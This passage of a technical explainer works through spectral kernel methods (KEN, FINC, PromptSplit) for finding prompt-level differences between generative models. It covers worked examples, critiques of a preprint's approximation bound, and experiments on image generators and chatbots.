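| Cats | 50% | 20% | +0.3 | +0.1 |
| Dogs | 30% | 30% | 0 | −0.3 |
| Horses | 20% | 50% | −0.3 | −0.8 |

With $\eta = 1$, the sign of an eigenvalue shows which model draws the animal more often, and its size shows by how much. With $\eta = 2$, an eigenvalue is positive only if A draws the animal more than twice as often as B. Raising $\eta$ therefore picks out the types that B rarely or never produces.

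When $\eta = 2$, a negative eigenvalue also doesn't necessarily mean that B produces something more often than A. The value for dogs is −0.3, although both models draw dogs equally often. To find what B produces more than twice as often as A, a researcher should swap the two models and run the comparison again.

KEN also combines the positive eigenvalues into a single score. If they are $\lambda_1, \lambda_2, \dots$ and add up to $S$, the score is

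$$\sum_i \lambda_i \log\frac{S}{\lambda_i}.$$

This is $S$ multiplied by the entropy, or evenness, of the shares $\lambda_i/S$. Two extra types of output with eigenvalues of 0.15 each would score 0.21, but one extra type with an eigenvalue of 0.3 would score 0. The score therefore measures variety. For model diffing, the eigenvectors matter more because they can be traced back to particular outputs.

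FINC (Fourier-based Identification of Novel Clusters) uses a faster, approximate calculation to find the eigenvectors of the same matrix. Zhang, Jalali and colleagues tested it on handwritten digits in *Unveiling Differences in Generative Models* (2024). They used an all-grey reference set and coloured half of the other set, giving each digit from 0 to 9 its own colour. FINC's ten leading eigenvectors corresponded to the ten kinds of coloured digit.

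They also compared images from GigaGAN, a text-to-image model, with real photographs from the MS-COCO collection. The results suggested that GigaGAN was less able to produce zebras, giraffes and trains.

FINC's results depend on the bandwidth $\sigma$ and the embedding network. A small $\sigma$ gave groups of very similar images, and a large one gave more varied groups. Repeating the GigaGAN comparison with two other embedding networks gave the same first two types of image but a different third.

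### How pooled outputs can hide a difference

FINC can reveal that a model draws too few zebras, but not which captions lead to the shortage. It can also miss a difference because it pools the outputs from all prompts.

Suppose half the prompts ask for a portrait of a nurse and half for a portrait of a carpenter. A draws every nurse as a woman and every carpenter as a man, and B does the reverse, so the two models differ on every prompt. Overall, though, each model's portraits are half women and half men. If the portraits show only faces, then $C_A = C_B$, and with $\eta = 1$ every eigenvalue of $\Lambda$ is zero.

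The example works only because the portraits don't reveal the prompt. If the nurses wore scrubs and the carpenters held saws, A's pool would contain women in scrubs and B's would contain men in scrubs, so FINC could detect the difference. Pooling is most harmful when the same output can answer many prompts, and "yes" and "no" are extreme cases.

Running FINC separately on each prompt would avoid pooling, but it would need many outputs per prompt. Lotfian and colleagues instead attach each output to its prompt and compare the pairs.

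### Joining each output to its prompt

PromptSplit gives every prompt $t$ a feature list $\phi_T(t)$ and every output $x$ a feature list $\phi_X(x)$. The joint feature list of the pair is their tensor product,

$$\phi(t,x) = \phi_T(t)\otimes\phi_X(x),$$

which contains every entry of the first list multiplied by every entry of the second. For example, $(a_1,a_2)\otimes(b_1,b_2) = (a_1b_1,\,a_1b_2,\,a_2b_1,\,a_2b_2)$.

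The inner product of two joint lists has a simple form. If a second pair has lists $a'$ and $b'$, then

$$\sum_{i,j}(a_ib_j)(a'_ib'_j) = \Bigl(\sum_i a_ia'_i\Bigr)\Bigl(\sum_j b_jb'_j\Bigr).$$

The similarity of two pairs is therefore the similarity of their prompts multiplied by the similarity of their outputs:

$$k\bigl((t,x),(t',x')\bigr) = k_T(t,t')\,k_X(x,x').$$

The product kernel multiplies the similarity of two prompts by the similarity of their outputs, so two prompt-output pairs are similar only if both their prompts and their outputs are. If the prompts have similarity 0.9 and the outputs 0.1, the pairs have similarity 0.09.

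The rest of the method follows KEN. Let $(t_i,x_i)$ be the $n$ prompt-output pairs from A and $(t'_j,y_j)$ the $m$ pairs from B. Then

$$C_A = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\phi(t_i,x_i)\phi(t_i,x_i)^\top,\qquad C_B = \frac1m\sum_{j=1}^m\phi(t'_j,y_j)\phi(t'_j,y_j)^\top,$$

$$\Lambda = C_A-\eta\,C_B.$$

As before, both models must receive the same mix of prompts.

An eigenvector of this $\Lambda$ is a mode of disagreement, and it involves prompts and outputs together. In the ideal case of orthogonal features, each combination of a prompt family $c$ and an output type $x$ has the eigenvalue

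$$\lambda = w_c\,\bigl(P(x\mid c)-\eta\,Q(x\mid c)\bigr),$$

where $w_c$ is the family's share of the prompts, and $P$ and $Q$ are the two models' output probabilities. The formula multiplies how common the family is by how far the models differ on it.

### Nurses and carpenters, worked by hand

With the joint features, the two models in the nurse and carpenter example no longer look the same. There are four combinations of prompt and picture. If the feature lists for the two prompts are orthogonal, and those for the two kinds of picture are too, then the four joint lists are also orthogonal.

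| Prompt and picture | Share of A's pairs | Share of B's pairs | Eigenvalue, $\eta = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse, woman | 1/2 | 0 | +1/2 |
| Nurse, man | 0 | 1/2 | −1/2 |
| Carpenter, woman | 0 | 1/2 | −1/2 |
| Carpenter, man | 1/2 | 0 | +1/2 |

The positive eigenvalues correspond to what A draws more often than B, and the negative ones to what B draws more often. If the models differed less, with A drawing 90 per cent of nurses as women and B 60 per cent, the eigenvalue for "nurse, woman" would fall to $\tfrac12(0.9-0.6)=0.15$.

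Kernel distances like those Gao and colleagues used are often based on the difference between two average feature lists. Here that difference would be a single list mixing all four rows of the table. The covariance difference has several eigenvectors, so it can represent nurses and carpenters separately.

In practice an embedding network will represent portraits of a man and a woman as partly alike. Let their feature lists be $g$ for the man and $f$ for the woman, with similarity $s = f^\top g$. On the nurse prompts, the difference is

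$$\tfrac12\bigl(ff^\top-gg^\top\bigr).$$

This matrix has two eigenvalues that aren't zero. Two facts about the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, are enough to find them. The eigenvalues add up to the trace, which is $\tfrac12(1-1)=0$, so they must be $+\lambda$ and $-\lambda$. Their squares add up to the trace of the squared matrix, which is $\tfrac14(1+1-2s^2)$. Hence

$$2\lambda^2=\tfrac12(1-s^2),\qquad \lambda=\tfrac12\sqrt{1-s^2}.$$

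The carpenter prompts give the same two values. The eigenvalues are the original $\pm 0.5$ at $s=0$, $\pm0.4$ at $s=0.6$, and about $\pm0.07$ at $s=0.99$, even though the models still disagree on every prompt.

The same thing happens if the two prompts look alike to the embedding network. If their similarity is $p$, the whole difference becomes a tensor product of a prompt part and an output part, and its eigenvalues are

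$$\pm\tfrac12\sqrt{(1-p^2)(1-s^2)},$$

with each sign occurring twice. When $p=1$ the kernel can't tell a nurse prompt from a carpenter prompt, the eigenvalues are zero, and PromptSplit is as blind to this difference as FINC.

### Choosing how wide a prompt family is

The bandwidth of the prompt kernel controls $p$, so it sets how broad a prompt family is. When the bandwidth is very large, $k_T$ is close to 1 for every pair of prompts, so only the outputs matter and PromptSplit gives the same results as FINC.

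With a very small bandwidth, each prompt resembles only itself. Suppose there are $n$ different prompts, each with one output per model. By the same calculation as before, each prompt then has its own pair of eigenvalues,

$$\pm\frac1n\sqrt{1-s_i^2},$$

where $s_i$ is the similarity of the two models' outputs to prompt $i$. None of these values can exceed $1/n$, and each rests on only one output from each model.

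PromptSplit is useful between these extremes. Similar prompts share an eigenvector, and their outputs together provide evidence that a single output can't. This pools similar prompts as described earlier, with the same trade-off between bias and noise. Unlike k-means, PromptSplit doesn't require assigning prompts to groups first, and a prompt can belong partly to several modes. Lotfian and colleagues call the leading eigenvectors "soft modes of discrepancy" in the ICML abstract.

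The experiments used bandwidths that kept the gap between the largest eigenvalues below 0.01. That rule doesn't measure whether the resulting families make sense to a reader, so it would be wise to try several bandwidths.

### The same eigenvalues from a smaller matrix

The joint lists are too long to use directly. CLIP embeddings commonly have 512 numbers. If the prompt and the output each have an embedding of that length, and the kernel is a plain inner product of embeddings, the joint list has $512\times512 = 262{,}144$ entries and $\Lambda$ has nearly 69 billion. With Gaussian kernels, $\Lambda$ has infinitely many entries.

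However, a much smaller matrix of similarities has the same non-zero eigenvalues. Let $F$ be a matrix with one column per pair, where A's columns are $\phi(t_i,x_i)/\sqrt n$ and B's are $\phi(t'_j,y_j)/\sqrt m$. Let $E$ be a diagonal matrix with 1 for each of A's pairs and $-\eta$ for each of B's. Then

$$\Lambda = F E F^\top.$$

Now change the order of multiplication and define $K = E F^\top F$. The product $F^\top F$ contains only inner products between pairs, which the product kernel supplies. Written out in blocks,

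$$K=\begin{bmatrix}\frac1n K_{AA} & \frac{1}{\sqrt{nm}}K_{AB}\\[4pt] -\frac{\eta}{\sqrt{nm}}K_{AB}^\top & -\frac{\eta}{m}K_{BB}\end{bmatrix}.$$

Each entry of $K_{AB}$ is the similarity between one of A's pairs and one of B's, $k_T(t_i,t'_j)\,k_X(x_i,y_j)$. The diagonal blocks contain the similarities between pairs from the same model. Each block is the entry-by-entry (Hadamard) product of a table of prompt similarities and a table of output similarities. With 1,000 pairs from each model, $K$ has 2,000 rows and 2,000 columns, however long the feature lists are.

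To see that the eigenvalues match, suppose $Ku=\lambda u$ with $\lambda\neq0$, and set $v = Fu$. Then

$$\Lambda v = F E F^\top F u = F K u = \lambda F u = \lambda v.$$

So $v$ is an eigenvector of $\Lambda$ with the same eigenvalue. (It can't be zero, because then $Ku$ would be zero too.) Written out,

$$v=\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}u_i\,\phi(t_i,x_i)+\frac{1}{\sqrt m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}u_{n+j}\,\phi(t'_j,y_j).$$

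The preprint gives this formula without the factors $1/\sqrt n$ and $1/\sqrt m$. If the two models have equal numbers of pairs, the omission changes only the length of $v$, which doesn't matter. If the numbers differ, $v$ is generally no longer an eigenvector. For example, with four times as many pairs from B as from A, B's pairs get twice the relative weight they should have.

$K$ isn't symmetric, because the factor $-\eta$ appears in only one of the two off-diagonal blocks. General eigenvalue routines for non-symmetric matrices are slow. KEN therefore factors $F^\top F$ as $V^\top V$, where $V$ has only zeros below its diagonal, and uses the symmetric matrix $VEV^\top$, which has the same non-zero eigenvalues as $K$. In a timing test by Zhang and colleagues with 10,000 images in each set, this reduced KEN's running time on an ordinary processor from 1,130 to 266 seconds. The same factorisation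 works for PromptSplit.

### How strongly each pair contributes

An eigenvector is only a list of numbers, so researchers interpret it by looking at the prompts and outputs that align with it most. Attribution measures that alignment. For an eigenvector $v$ scaled to length 1, define the attribution of a pair as the squared projection of its features on $v$:

$$\alpha_v(t,x)=\bigl(v^\top\phi(t,x)\bigr)^2.$$

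Its value lies between 0 and 1. FINC ranks images by the projection itself, without squaring it. Squaring removes the sign, which is partly arbitrary because if $v$ is an eigenvector, so is $-v$.

Squaring also gives an exact link between attributions and the eigenvalue. Since $v$ has length 1, $\lambda=v^\top\Lambda v$. Substituting the definition of $\Lambda$ gives

$$\lambda = v^\top C_A v-\eta\,v^\top C_B v=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\alpha_v(t_i,x_i)-\frac{\eta}{m}\sum_{j=1}^m\alpha_v(t'_j,y_j).$$

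The eigenvalue is A's average attribution minus $\eta$ times B's. With $\eta=1$, an eigenvalue of 0.05 means A's pairs have an average attribution 0.05 higher than B's. The averages could be 0.06 and 0.01, in which case B seldom produces the pattern, or 0.40 and 0.35, in which case both models produce it often. The two averages are therefore worth reporting along with the eigenvalue.

When the outputs in the nurse and carpenter example are partly alike, with $s=0.6$, the positive eigenvector on the nurse prompts is proportional to the nurse's feature list combined with $f-\tfrac13g$. Pictures of female nurses have an attribution of 0.9, pictures of male nurses 0.1, and pictures of carpenters 0. Since half of the prompts are for nurses, A's average is 0.45 and B's is 0.05. The difference of 0.40 matches the formula $\tfrac12\sqrt{1-s^2}$.

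The carpenter prompts also have an eigenvalue of 0.40. When two eigenvalues are equal, any mixture of their eigenvectors is also an eigenvector, so a computer might return one mode for nurses and one for carpenters, or two modes that each contain both. If nurses made up 60 per cent of the prompts, the eigenvalues would differ and the modes would separate. When eigenvalues are equal, a researcher can add up the attributions over their modes, because the total is the same whichever mixture the computer returned.

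Each pair's feature list has length 1, so its attributions over a complete set of orthogonal directions add up to 1. A pair therefore can't have a high attribution to many modes at once.

For pairs already in the comparison, the entries of $u$ are enough to compute the attribution. If $\lVert v\rVert$ is the length of $v$ before scaling, the attributions are

$$\frac{n\lambda^2u_i^2}{\lVert v\rVert^2}\ \text{ for A's pairs,}\qquad \frac{m\lambda^2u_{n+j}^2}{\eta^2\lVert v\rVert^2}\ \text{ for B's.}$$

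Ranking the pairs by the size of their entry in $u$ gives the right order within one model, but across the models it does so only if $n=m$ and $\eta=1$.

A full comparison then has five steps:

1. Send the same prompts to both models and embed all the prompts and outputs. Lotfian and colleagues used the networks Sentence-BERT for text and DINOv2 for images.
2. Choose $\eta$ and the two bandwidths, and compute the similarities.
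3. Multiply the prompt and output similarities entry by entry to form $K$, and find its largest positive eigenvalues.
4. For each of these, rank the pairs by attribution and read the prompts and outputs at the top of the ranking.
5. Swap A and B to find the patterns that are more common in B. With $\eta=1$, the negative eigenvalues from step 3 already give them.

### Random projection and its cost

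The time to find all the eigenvalues of $K$ grows with the cube of its size, so ten times as many pairs take about a thousand times as long. Lotfian and colleagues measured 0.86 seconds for 1,000 pairs per model and 903 seconds for 10,000.

Random projection avoids this by replacing the joint feature list with a list of $r$ random numbers chosen so that inner products stay roughly the same. For Gaussian kernels the standard choice is random Fourier features. The Gaussian kernel equals an average of cosines,

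$$k(x,x')=\mathbb{E}_\omega\bigl[\cos\bigl(\omega^\top(x-x')\bigr)\bigr],$$

where $\omega$ is a random list of frequencies drawn from a normal distribution with variance $1/\sigma^2$. Averaging over a limited number of draws therefore gives an estimate of the similarity.

For pairs, PromptSplit draws one set of frequencies $\omega_T$ for the prompt and an independent set $\omega_X$ for the output, and records the two numbers

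$$\cos(\omega_T^\top t+\omega_X^\top x),\qquad \sin(\omega_T^\top t+\omega_X^\top x).$$

It repeats this $r/2$ times and multiplies the whole list by $\sqrt{2/r}$. Because $\cos a\cos b+\sin a\sin b=\cos(a-b)$, the inner product of two such lists is an average of

$$\cos\bigl(\omega_T^\top(t-t')+\omega_X^\top(x-x')\bigr).$$

The expected value of this cosine is $k_T(t,t')\,k_X(x,x')$ because the two sets of frequencies are independent. The short lists therefore approximate the product kernel without forming the long tensor product.

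For other kernels with a finite feature list, the method multiplies the prompt's list by one matrix of random normal numbers and the output's list by another, then multiplies the two results entry by entry. The preprint is inconsistent about how to scale these numbers. Dividing the final list by $\sqrt r$ gives the right inner products on average. A different factor would scale every eigenvalue equally without changing their order or the eigenvectors.

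Either way, the method computes $\Lambda$ directly as an $r \times r$ matrix. Building it takes on the order of $nr^2$ operations, and finding its eigenvectors takes on the order of $r^3$. The table shows measured times in seconds for image captions on one GPU.

| Pairs per model | Exact | $r=1{,}000$ | $r=3{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.9 | 4.2 | 88.2 |
| 5,000 | 111.9 | 5.4 | 162.8 |
| 10,000 | 902.8 | 7.8 | 158.5 |
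| 30,000 | – | 17.8 | 207.0 |

Lotfian and colleagues normally used $r=3{,}000$. At that setting, the exact calculation was still faster than the approximation with 5,000 pairs per model, so someone comparing two chatbots on a few thousand prompts has no reason to approximate. At 30,000 pairs, only the approximation was practical.

FINC shows similar savings. With 2,000 random frequencies, it compared two sets of 250,000 images in 74 seconds on a graphics processor, while KEN ran out of memory above 10,000. Random features also make it easy to apply a mode to held-out prompts. Once a researcher has an eigenvector, they can score a new pair from its own short list of random features, without computing its similarity to every earlier pair.

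### How accurate is the approximation?

The abstract of the PromptSplit preprint states that the error is of order $1/r^2$, which would mean that doubling $r$ cuts the error to a quarter. The theorem in the same preprint gives a much slower rate. It states that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\bigl\lVert\lambda(K)-\lambda(\widetilde K)\bigr\rVert\le\sqrt{\frac{8+8\eta^2}{r}}\left(1+\sqrt{2\log\frac1\delta}\right).$$

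Here $\lambda(K)$ and $\lambda(\widetilde K)$ are the lists of exact and approximate eigenvalues, and the left-hand side is the square root of the sum of their squared differences. This error is of order $1/\sqrt r$, so halving it takes four times as many features. An appendix also refers to $1/\sqrt r$, and nothing in the proof supports $1/r^2$. Lotfian and colleagues no longer give a rate in the abstract of the ICML version and promise only "a controlled approximation".

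Even the proof of the slower rate has a gap. Its last step uses the Hoffman-Wielandt inequality, by which the eigenvalues of a symmetric matrix change no more than its entries do, when both changes are measured as the square root of a sum of squares. But $K$ isn't symmetric, although the preprint describes it that way, and the inequality can fail badly for matrices like $K$.

A tiny case shows this. Take one prompt and one output from each model, with similarity $s$ between the outputs and $\eta=1$. Then

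$$K=\begin{bmatrix}1&s\\-s&-1\end{bmatrix},\qquad \lambda=\pm\sqrt{1-s^2}.$$

If $s$ is 1, both eigenvalues are 0. If $s$ changes to 0.98, two entries move by 0.02 each, a total change of about 0.028 by this measure. But the eigenvalues move to about $\pm0.199$, a total change of 0.28, which is ten times as large as the inequality allows. The proof therefore doesn't establish the stated rate. The example doesn't disprove the theorem, because Fourier features give exactly the right similarity for identical outputs and so would never make this particular error. The proof also assumes that each random feature is bounded, which holds for the Fourier version but not for the one with random normal matrices.

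In the earlier FINC paper, Zhang and colleagues had already pointed out that standard bounds don't apply to a non-symmetric matrix, so they worked with a symmetric matrix that has the same non-zero eigenvalues. This gives a weaker result. With $r$ features, the error is of order $r^{-1/4}$ apart from a logarithmic factor, so halving it takes about 16 times as many features.

FINC's theorem also applies to PromptSplit with Gaussian kernels. The product of a Gaussian kernel on prompts and one on outputs is itself a Gaussian kernel on a longer embedding, made by dividing each embedding by its bandwidth and concatenating the two. With these kernels, PromptSplit is therefore mathematically the same as FINC applied to prompt-output pairs.

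Neither bound is very useful at the sizes researchers work with. With $\eta=1$, $r=3{,}000$ and 95 per cent confidence, the preprint's formula allows a total error of 0.25, while the highest eigenvalue shown in the preprint's comparison of two image generators on occupation prompts was about 0.065. With 3,000 random frequencies and 30,000 pairs per model, FINC's formula allows an error of about 2.1, although no eigenvalue of $\Lambda$ can exceed 1. Both bounds are worst-case limits, and the actual errors are probably far smaller.

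The preprint's theorem also covers only the eigenvalues, but researchers use the eigenvectors to choose which prompts to read. When two eigenvalues are close, a small error can mix their eigenvectors, much as an exact tie does. Researchers can check the eigenvectors by repeating the calculation with more features and with fresh random draws. In one such check, Lotfian and colleagues found nearly the same leading modes with $r=3{,}000$ as with $r=5{,}000$, but the smaller modes were noisier at $r=800$.

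## What the spectral method has found, and what it can miss

Lotfian and colleagues first tested PromptSplit on differences they had planted, so they knew which prompts it should find. They then ran it on real image generators and chatbots, where the correct prompts are unknown.

### Planted differences

The first test used two sets of pictures of handwritten digits in place of the outputs of two models. There were 20 prompts, asking for each digit once in grey and once in colour, with 1,000 pictures per prompt. One set had grey pictures under the colour prompts for 5 to 9, and the other had coloured pictures under the grey prompts for 0 to 4. The sets therefore differed on ten prompts, and the ten leading modes matched exactly those ten.

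The second test compared DeepSeek-R1 with itself under two sets of instructions, using prompts on three topics. The instructions changed its answers about film genres from action to horror, and its answers about historical events from the fall of the Roman Empire to the Peloponnesian War. They were meant to leave the third topic, promoting green products, unchanged. PromptSplit produced two large positive eigenvalues, one for each altered topic. It also produced two in a similar test with images, where cityscapes and forests changed style but mountains didn't.

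A third test used simulated embeddings instead of real models. Each side had eight clusters of 100 random points, with one prompt per cluster. When $k$ clusters differed between the sides, the method gave $k$ large positive eigenvalues and $k$ large negative ones. When none differed, all the eigenvalues were close to zero. The theory predicts this because each differing cluster contains one pattern that only A produces and one that only B produces. With tight, well-separated clusters of equal size, the large eigenvalues would be $+1/8$ and $-1/8$.

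These results are encouraging, but the tests were easy. The planted changes affected whole families, and the smallest family made up a twentieth of the prompts. The families were also far apart, which suits the method, since Zhang and colleagues developed the theory behind KEN for mixtures of well-separated components. In the digit test, one could have averaged each model's pictures for each of the 20 prompts and ranked the prompts by the difference between the two averages. None of the tests hid a small family among thousands of varied prompts, which is the situation the method is meant for.

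### Nurses, tennis courts and Morgan Freeman

The first real comparison was between the image generators PixArt-Σ and Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), on portraits of people in nine occupations. The nurse prompts gave the largest eigenvalue, about 0.065. Carpenters and teachers came next among the examples shown, with differences that Lotfian and colleagues interpreted as biases in age or gender. The judge prompts gave an eigenvalue of about 0.016, and the two models' portraits of judges looked much the same.

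If the nine occupations were equally common and the embedding kept them fully apart, a total difference on one of them would give a value of $1/9$, or about 0.11. The value for nurses was nearly 60 per cent of this rough upper limit, and the value for judges was 14 per cent.

The researchers also ran both generators on 30,000 captions from the MS-COCO collection. The strongest disagreements involved the geometry of tennis courts, the placement of plates, and scenes with ramps. Nobody planted these differences or sorted the captions by subject, so this is better evidence that the method can find families by itself. However, the descriptions are the researchers' own interpretation of the top-ranked pictures.

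For text, PromptSplit compared Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 on 20,000 questions from NQ-Open, a set of general-knowledge questions. The models differed notably on questions about actors and US presidents. Qwen answered "Morgan Freeman" when asked who played Kelly in the television series *Saved by the Bell*, Jessie in the same series and Nell Jones in *NCIS: Los Angeles*, and who voiced Gaston in *Beauty and the Beast*. Gemma named a different person for each question. All eight answers are wrong, so a correctness score would show a tie on these questions and miss the difference that PromptSplit found.

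The method probably found this difference so easily because Qwen kept giving the same answer. Suppose actor questions make up 5 per cent of the prompts. If A always answers "Morgan Freeman" and B never does, the eigenvalue is 0.05. If A instead names 100 wrong actors equally often, and the embedding treats the names as unrelated, that 0.05 is split into 100 eigenvalues of 0.0005. The models disagree just as often in both cases, but the second difference would be very hard to see.

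A separate experiment involved the same kind of contrast between Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3. It used 10,000 answers from each model on each of three topics: celebrities, American cities and fast cars. Gemma mostly gave one or two answers per topic, while Llama's answers were more varied. The three leading modes corresponded to the three topics, and simple counts of the answers confirmed the difference in variety.

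The published examples also show why the prompts in a mode need careful reading. In a comparison of Llama with NQ-Open's own reference answers, one leading mode concerned who played which role. It included a question about Black Widow in *Iron Man 2*, for which both answers were Scarlett Johansson. A mode about release dates included the iPhone 5, for which the answers "September 2012" and "September 21, 2012" differ only in precision. Conversely, in a comparison of Gemma with Llama, the examples of questions with similar answers included one about a soap opera role, for which Gemma answered Michael Bolton and Llama answered that it wasn't sure.

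A mode may not have a topic. One mode grouped questions about the chickenpox vaccine, the minimum drinking age, a pop compilation and a brewery. They are all "when" questions, with reference answers between 1983 and 1986. The similar answers seem to have contributed to this grouping at least as much as the prompts did.

### How much data and computing it takes

Lotfian and colleagues repeated the comparison of SDXL with PixArt-Σ using 5,000 to 90,000 pairs per model. With 5,000 to 10,000 pairs, the main modes were already present, with a few flaws. From 30,000 pairs upward, the order of the leading modes hardly changed. The runs above 30,000 pairs reused the same captions with new random seeds, so they show that the modes persist in newly generated images, but they don't test new prompts.

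The number of random features, $r$, mattered in a similar way. The order of the modes settled between $r=1{,}500$ and $r=2{,}000$. Eigenvalues were noticeably smaller at $r=800$, so they aren't directly comparable between runs with different $r$.

Using $r=2{,}000$ is also faster. With 10,000 pairs per model, it took 64 seconds, compared with 158 seconds for $r=3{,}000$ and 903 seconds for the exact calculation. With 30,000 pairs it took 72 seconds, so this setting is a sensible choice for a first look. These timings are probably rough, since at $r=3{,}000$ the run with 5,000 pairs took slightly longer than the run with 10,000.

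### No baseline and no error bars

The preprint doesn't compare the spectral method with plain clustering. An obvious baseline would group the prompts with k-means and rank the groups by the distance between the two models' average outputs. Without that comparison, readers can't tell how much the spectral calculation adds. The preprint also doesn't report recovery rates, such as the share of planted differences found as they become rarer or weaker. By contrast, *Discovering Divergent Representations between Text to Image Models* (2025) evaluates its method, CompCon, on 60 known differences alongside other methods.

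The lack of error bars matters because chance alone produces eigenvalues. Suppose A and B are identical, and half of 1,000 prompts belong to a family on which each model gives one of two very different answers with equal probability. Each model answers 500 of these prompts, so luck typically separates their shares by about 3 percentage points. The resulting eigenvalues are about

$$\pm\,0.5\times0.032=\pm\,0.016.$$

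The eigenvalue for judges is the same size. The two cases aren't directly comparable, because the numbers of images and the spread of the outputs differ, but it would be rash to treat 0.016 as a real difference without knowing what eigenvalue two batches from the same model would give.

### A slight habit can outrank a complete reversal

Because common families get larger eigenvalues, the ranking of the modes can be misleading. For a family with share $w$ of the prompts, on which A always gives one output and B another with similarity $s$, the calculation used earlier for nurses gives

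$$\lambda=\pm\,w\sqrt{1-s^2}.$$

The table applies this to four differences.

| Difference | Share of prompts | Similarity of outputs | Positive eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete reversal | 1% | 0 | 0.010 |
| Slight shift | 50% | 0.99 | 0.071 |
| Clear change of style | 10% | 0.6 | 0.080 |
| One changed digit | 10% | 0.999 | 0.004 |

The slight shift has an eigenvalue seven times that of the complete reversal. Someone who reads only the top few modes could easily learn that B is slightly more formal in half its responses and miss that it gives the opposite advice on a rare medical topic. SQL queries make up 0.6 per cent of the prompts on Chatbot Arena, so if the embedding kept them apart from everything else, they could never produce an eigenvalue above 0.006.

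Raising $\eta$ removes patterns that both models produce, but it doesn't solve this problem, because the family's share of the prompts still multiplies whatever remains. Using equal numbers of prompts from each topic works better. With 20 topics, a complete reversal on any one of them then gives an eigenvalue of 0.05. But the researcher must know the topics in advance, and the eigenvalues no longer reflect how often real users would notice the difference.

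### When two findings share one eigenvector

How badly a small error mixes two modes depends on the gap between their eigenvalues. Wu, Jalali and Farnia (2026), in *KODA*, give a standard bound for a symmetric matrix. If an error changes the matrix by at most $\varepsilon$, and the gap between the leading eigenvalue and the next is $\gamma$, the leading eigenvector turns by an angle $\theta$ with

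$$\sin\theta\le\frac{\varepsilon}{\gamma}.$$

Suppose, for example, that two unrelated families have eigenvalues of 0.050 and 0.048. With $r=3{,}000$ random Fourier features, a similarity that should be zero typically comes out at about 0.02 or −0.02. An error of that size between the two families would move about 14 per cent of the first family's attribution into the second mode. If the second eigenvalue were 0.030, the same error would move well under 1 per cent.

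In practice the mixing may be milder than this suggests. The ten planted digit families were all the same size, yet each leading mode corresponded to a single prompt. Some digits vary more in shape than others, which probably kept their eigenvalues distinct.

Wu, Jalali and Farnia raise a related objection to subtracting kernel matrices. They compare embedding networks rather than generative models, looking for items that one network groups tightly and another doesn't. The leading eigenvectors of a difference, they argue, may combine several effects or reflect structure that both sides share. Their alternative puts a cap on the second side. Translated to prompt-output pairs, it would look for the direction $v$ of length 1 that solves

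$$\max_v\; v^\top C_A v\quad\text{subject to}\quad v^\top C_B v\le\epsilon.$$

The two quantities are A's and B's average attributions. Ordinary subtraction ranks a pattern that averages 0.40 for A and 0.35 for B equally with one that averages 0.05 for A and 0 for B. A cap of 0.05 on B's average would exclude the first pattern. The solution is still an eigenvector of $C_A-\eta C_B$, but the cap determines $\eta$, so the researcher searches for its value instead of guessing.

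On photographs of animal faces, the ratio of the first direction's strength in one network to its strength in the other was about 20 times higher with the strictest cap than with plain subtraction. This isn't very surprising, because the method is designed to maximise something close to that ratio. Whether the cap also gives cleaner results for chatbots or image generators remains to be tested.

### Differences that the embedding doesn't register

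PromptSplit compares embeddings, so it can't find a difference that doesn't change the embeddings, and it can miss one that barely changes them. "The dose is 5 mg" and "The dose is 50 mg" differ by one character, and "safe" and "not safe" by one word. If the network gives such a pair a similarity of 0.999, the eigenvalue is less than a twentieth of what it would be for unrelated responses, as the last row of the table shows. A change of tone or length on the same prompts would probably rank far higher.

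The networks organise the same items differently. Wu, Jalali and Farnia searched a collection of portrait photographs for groups that were tightly clustered under DINOv2 but loosely clustered under CLIP. Clustering the DINOv2 embeddings recovered the groups with a score of 0.83, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, while clustering the CLIP embeddings scored 0.25. These scores show that a pattern can be obvious in one embedding and barely visible in another, but not how common this contrast is, because the search selected groups that had it. Changing the kernel from Gaussian to cosine similarity also changed which groups the search found.

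The NQ-Open results don't settle how serious this is for chatbots, because the answers were short, and a wrong name makes up much more of a three-word answer than of a three-paragraph one. For long responses, it makes sense to run the comparison with more than one embedding, or to replace the output features with something more specific, such as whether the answer is correct.

### Identical models, unequal prompts

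Unmatched prompts can produce larger eigenvalues than real differences between the models. Suppose A and B are identical, but 60 per cent of A's prompts are about coding and 40 per cent about cooking, with the shares reversed for B. If the responses on each topic are all alike, the eigenvalues are $+0.2$ for coding and $-0.2$ for cooking. Both are three times as large in magnitude as the eigenvalue for nurses.

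Missing responses can lead a researcher to make that mistake unintentionally. Suppose both models receive the same 1,000 prompts, B's provider blocks the 50 medical ones, and the researcher deletes the empty responses. Medical pairs now make up 5 per cent of A's data and none of B's, which can produce an eigenvalue of 0.05. Deleting those prompts from both models' data removes the false difference. If the blocking is itself of interest, it is better to keep the prompts and record the block as B's output.

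### What the whole spectrum can detect

With $\eta=1$, the eigenvalues also add up to a familiar measure of distance. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is the distance between two models' average feature lists. Write $z$ for a prompt-output pair. For a kernel $\kappa$, the squared MMD is

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2_\kappa=\operatorname{avg}_{A,A}\kappa(z,z')+\operatorname{avg}_{B,B}\kappa(z,z')-2\operatorname{avg}_{A,B}\kappa(z,z'),$$

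where the first average runs over pairs of items from A, the second over pairs from B, and the third over one item from each.

The sum of the squared eigenvalues of $\Lambda=C_A-C_B$ is the trace of $\Lambda^2$:

$$\sum_i\lambda_i^2=\operatorname{tr}(C_A^2)+\operatorname{tr}(C_B^2)-2\operatorname{tr}(C_AC_B).$$

Each covariance matrix is an average of terms $\phi(z)\phi(z)^\top$. For any two such terms,

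$$\operatorname{tr}\bigl(\phi(z)\phi(z)^\top\phi(z')\phi(z')^\top\bigr)=\bigl(\phi(z)^\top\phi(z')\bigr)^2=k(z,z')^2.$$

The three traces are therefore the three averages in the MMD formula, with $k^2$ in place of $\kappa$:

$$\sum_i\lambda_i^2=\mathrm{MMD}^2_{k^2}.$$

Hoyos-Osorio and Sánchez-Giraldo (2023) state this identity for covariance matrices in general in *The Representation Jensen-Shannon Divergence*. It holds in the nurse and carpenter example. The eigenvalues are $\pm\tfrac12$, each occurring twice, so their squares add up to 1. The averages of $k^2$ are $\tfrac12$ within each model and 0 between them, which also gives 1.

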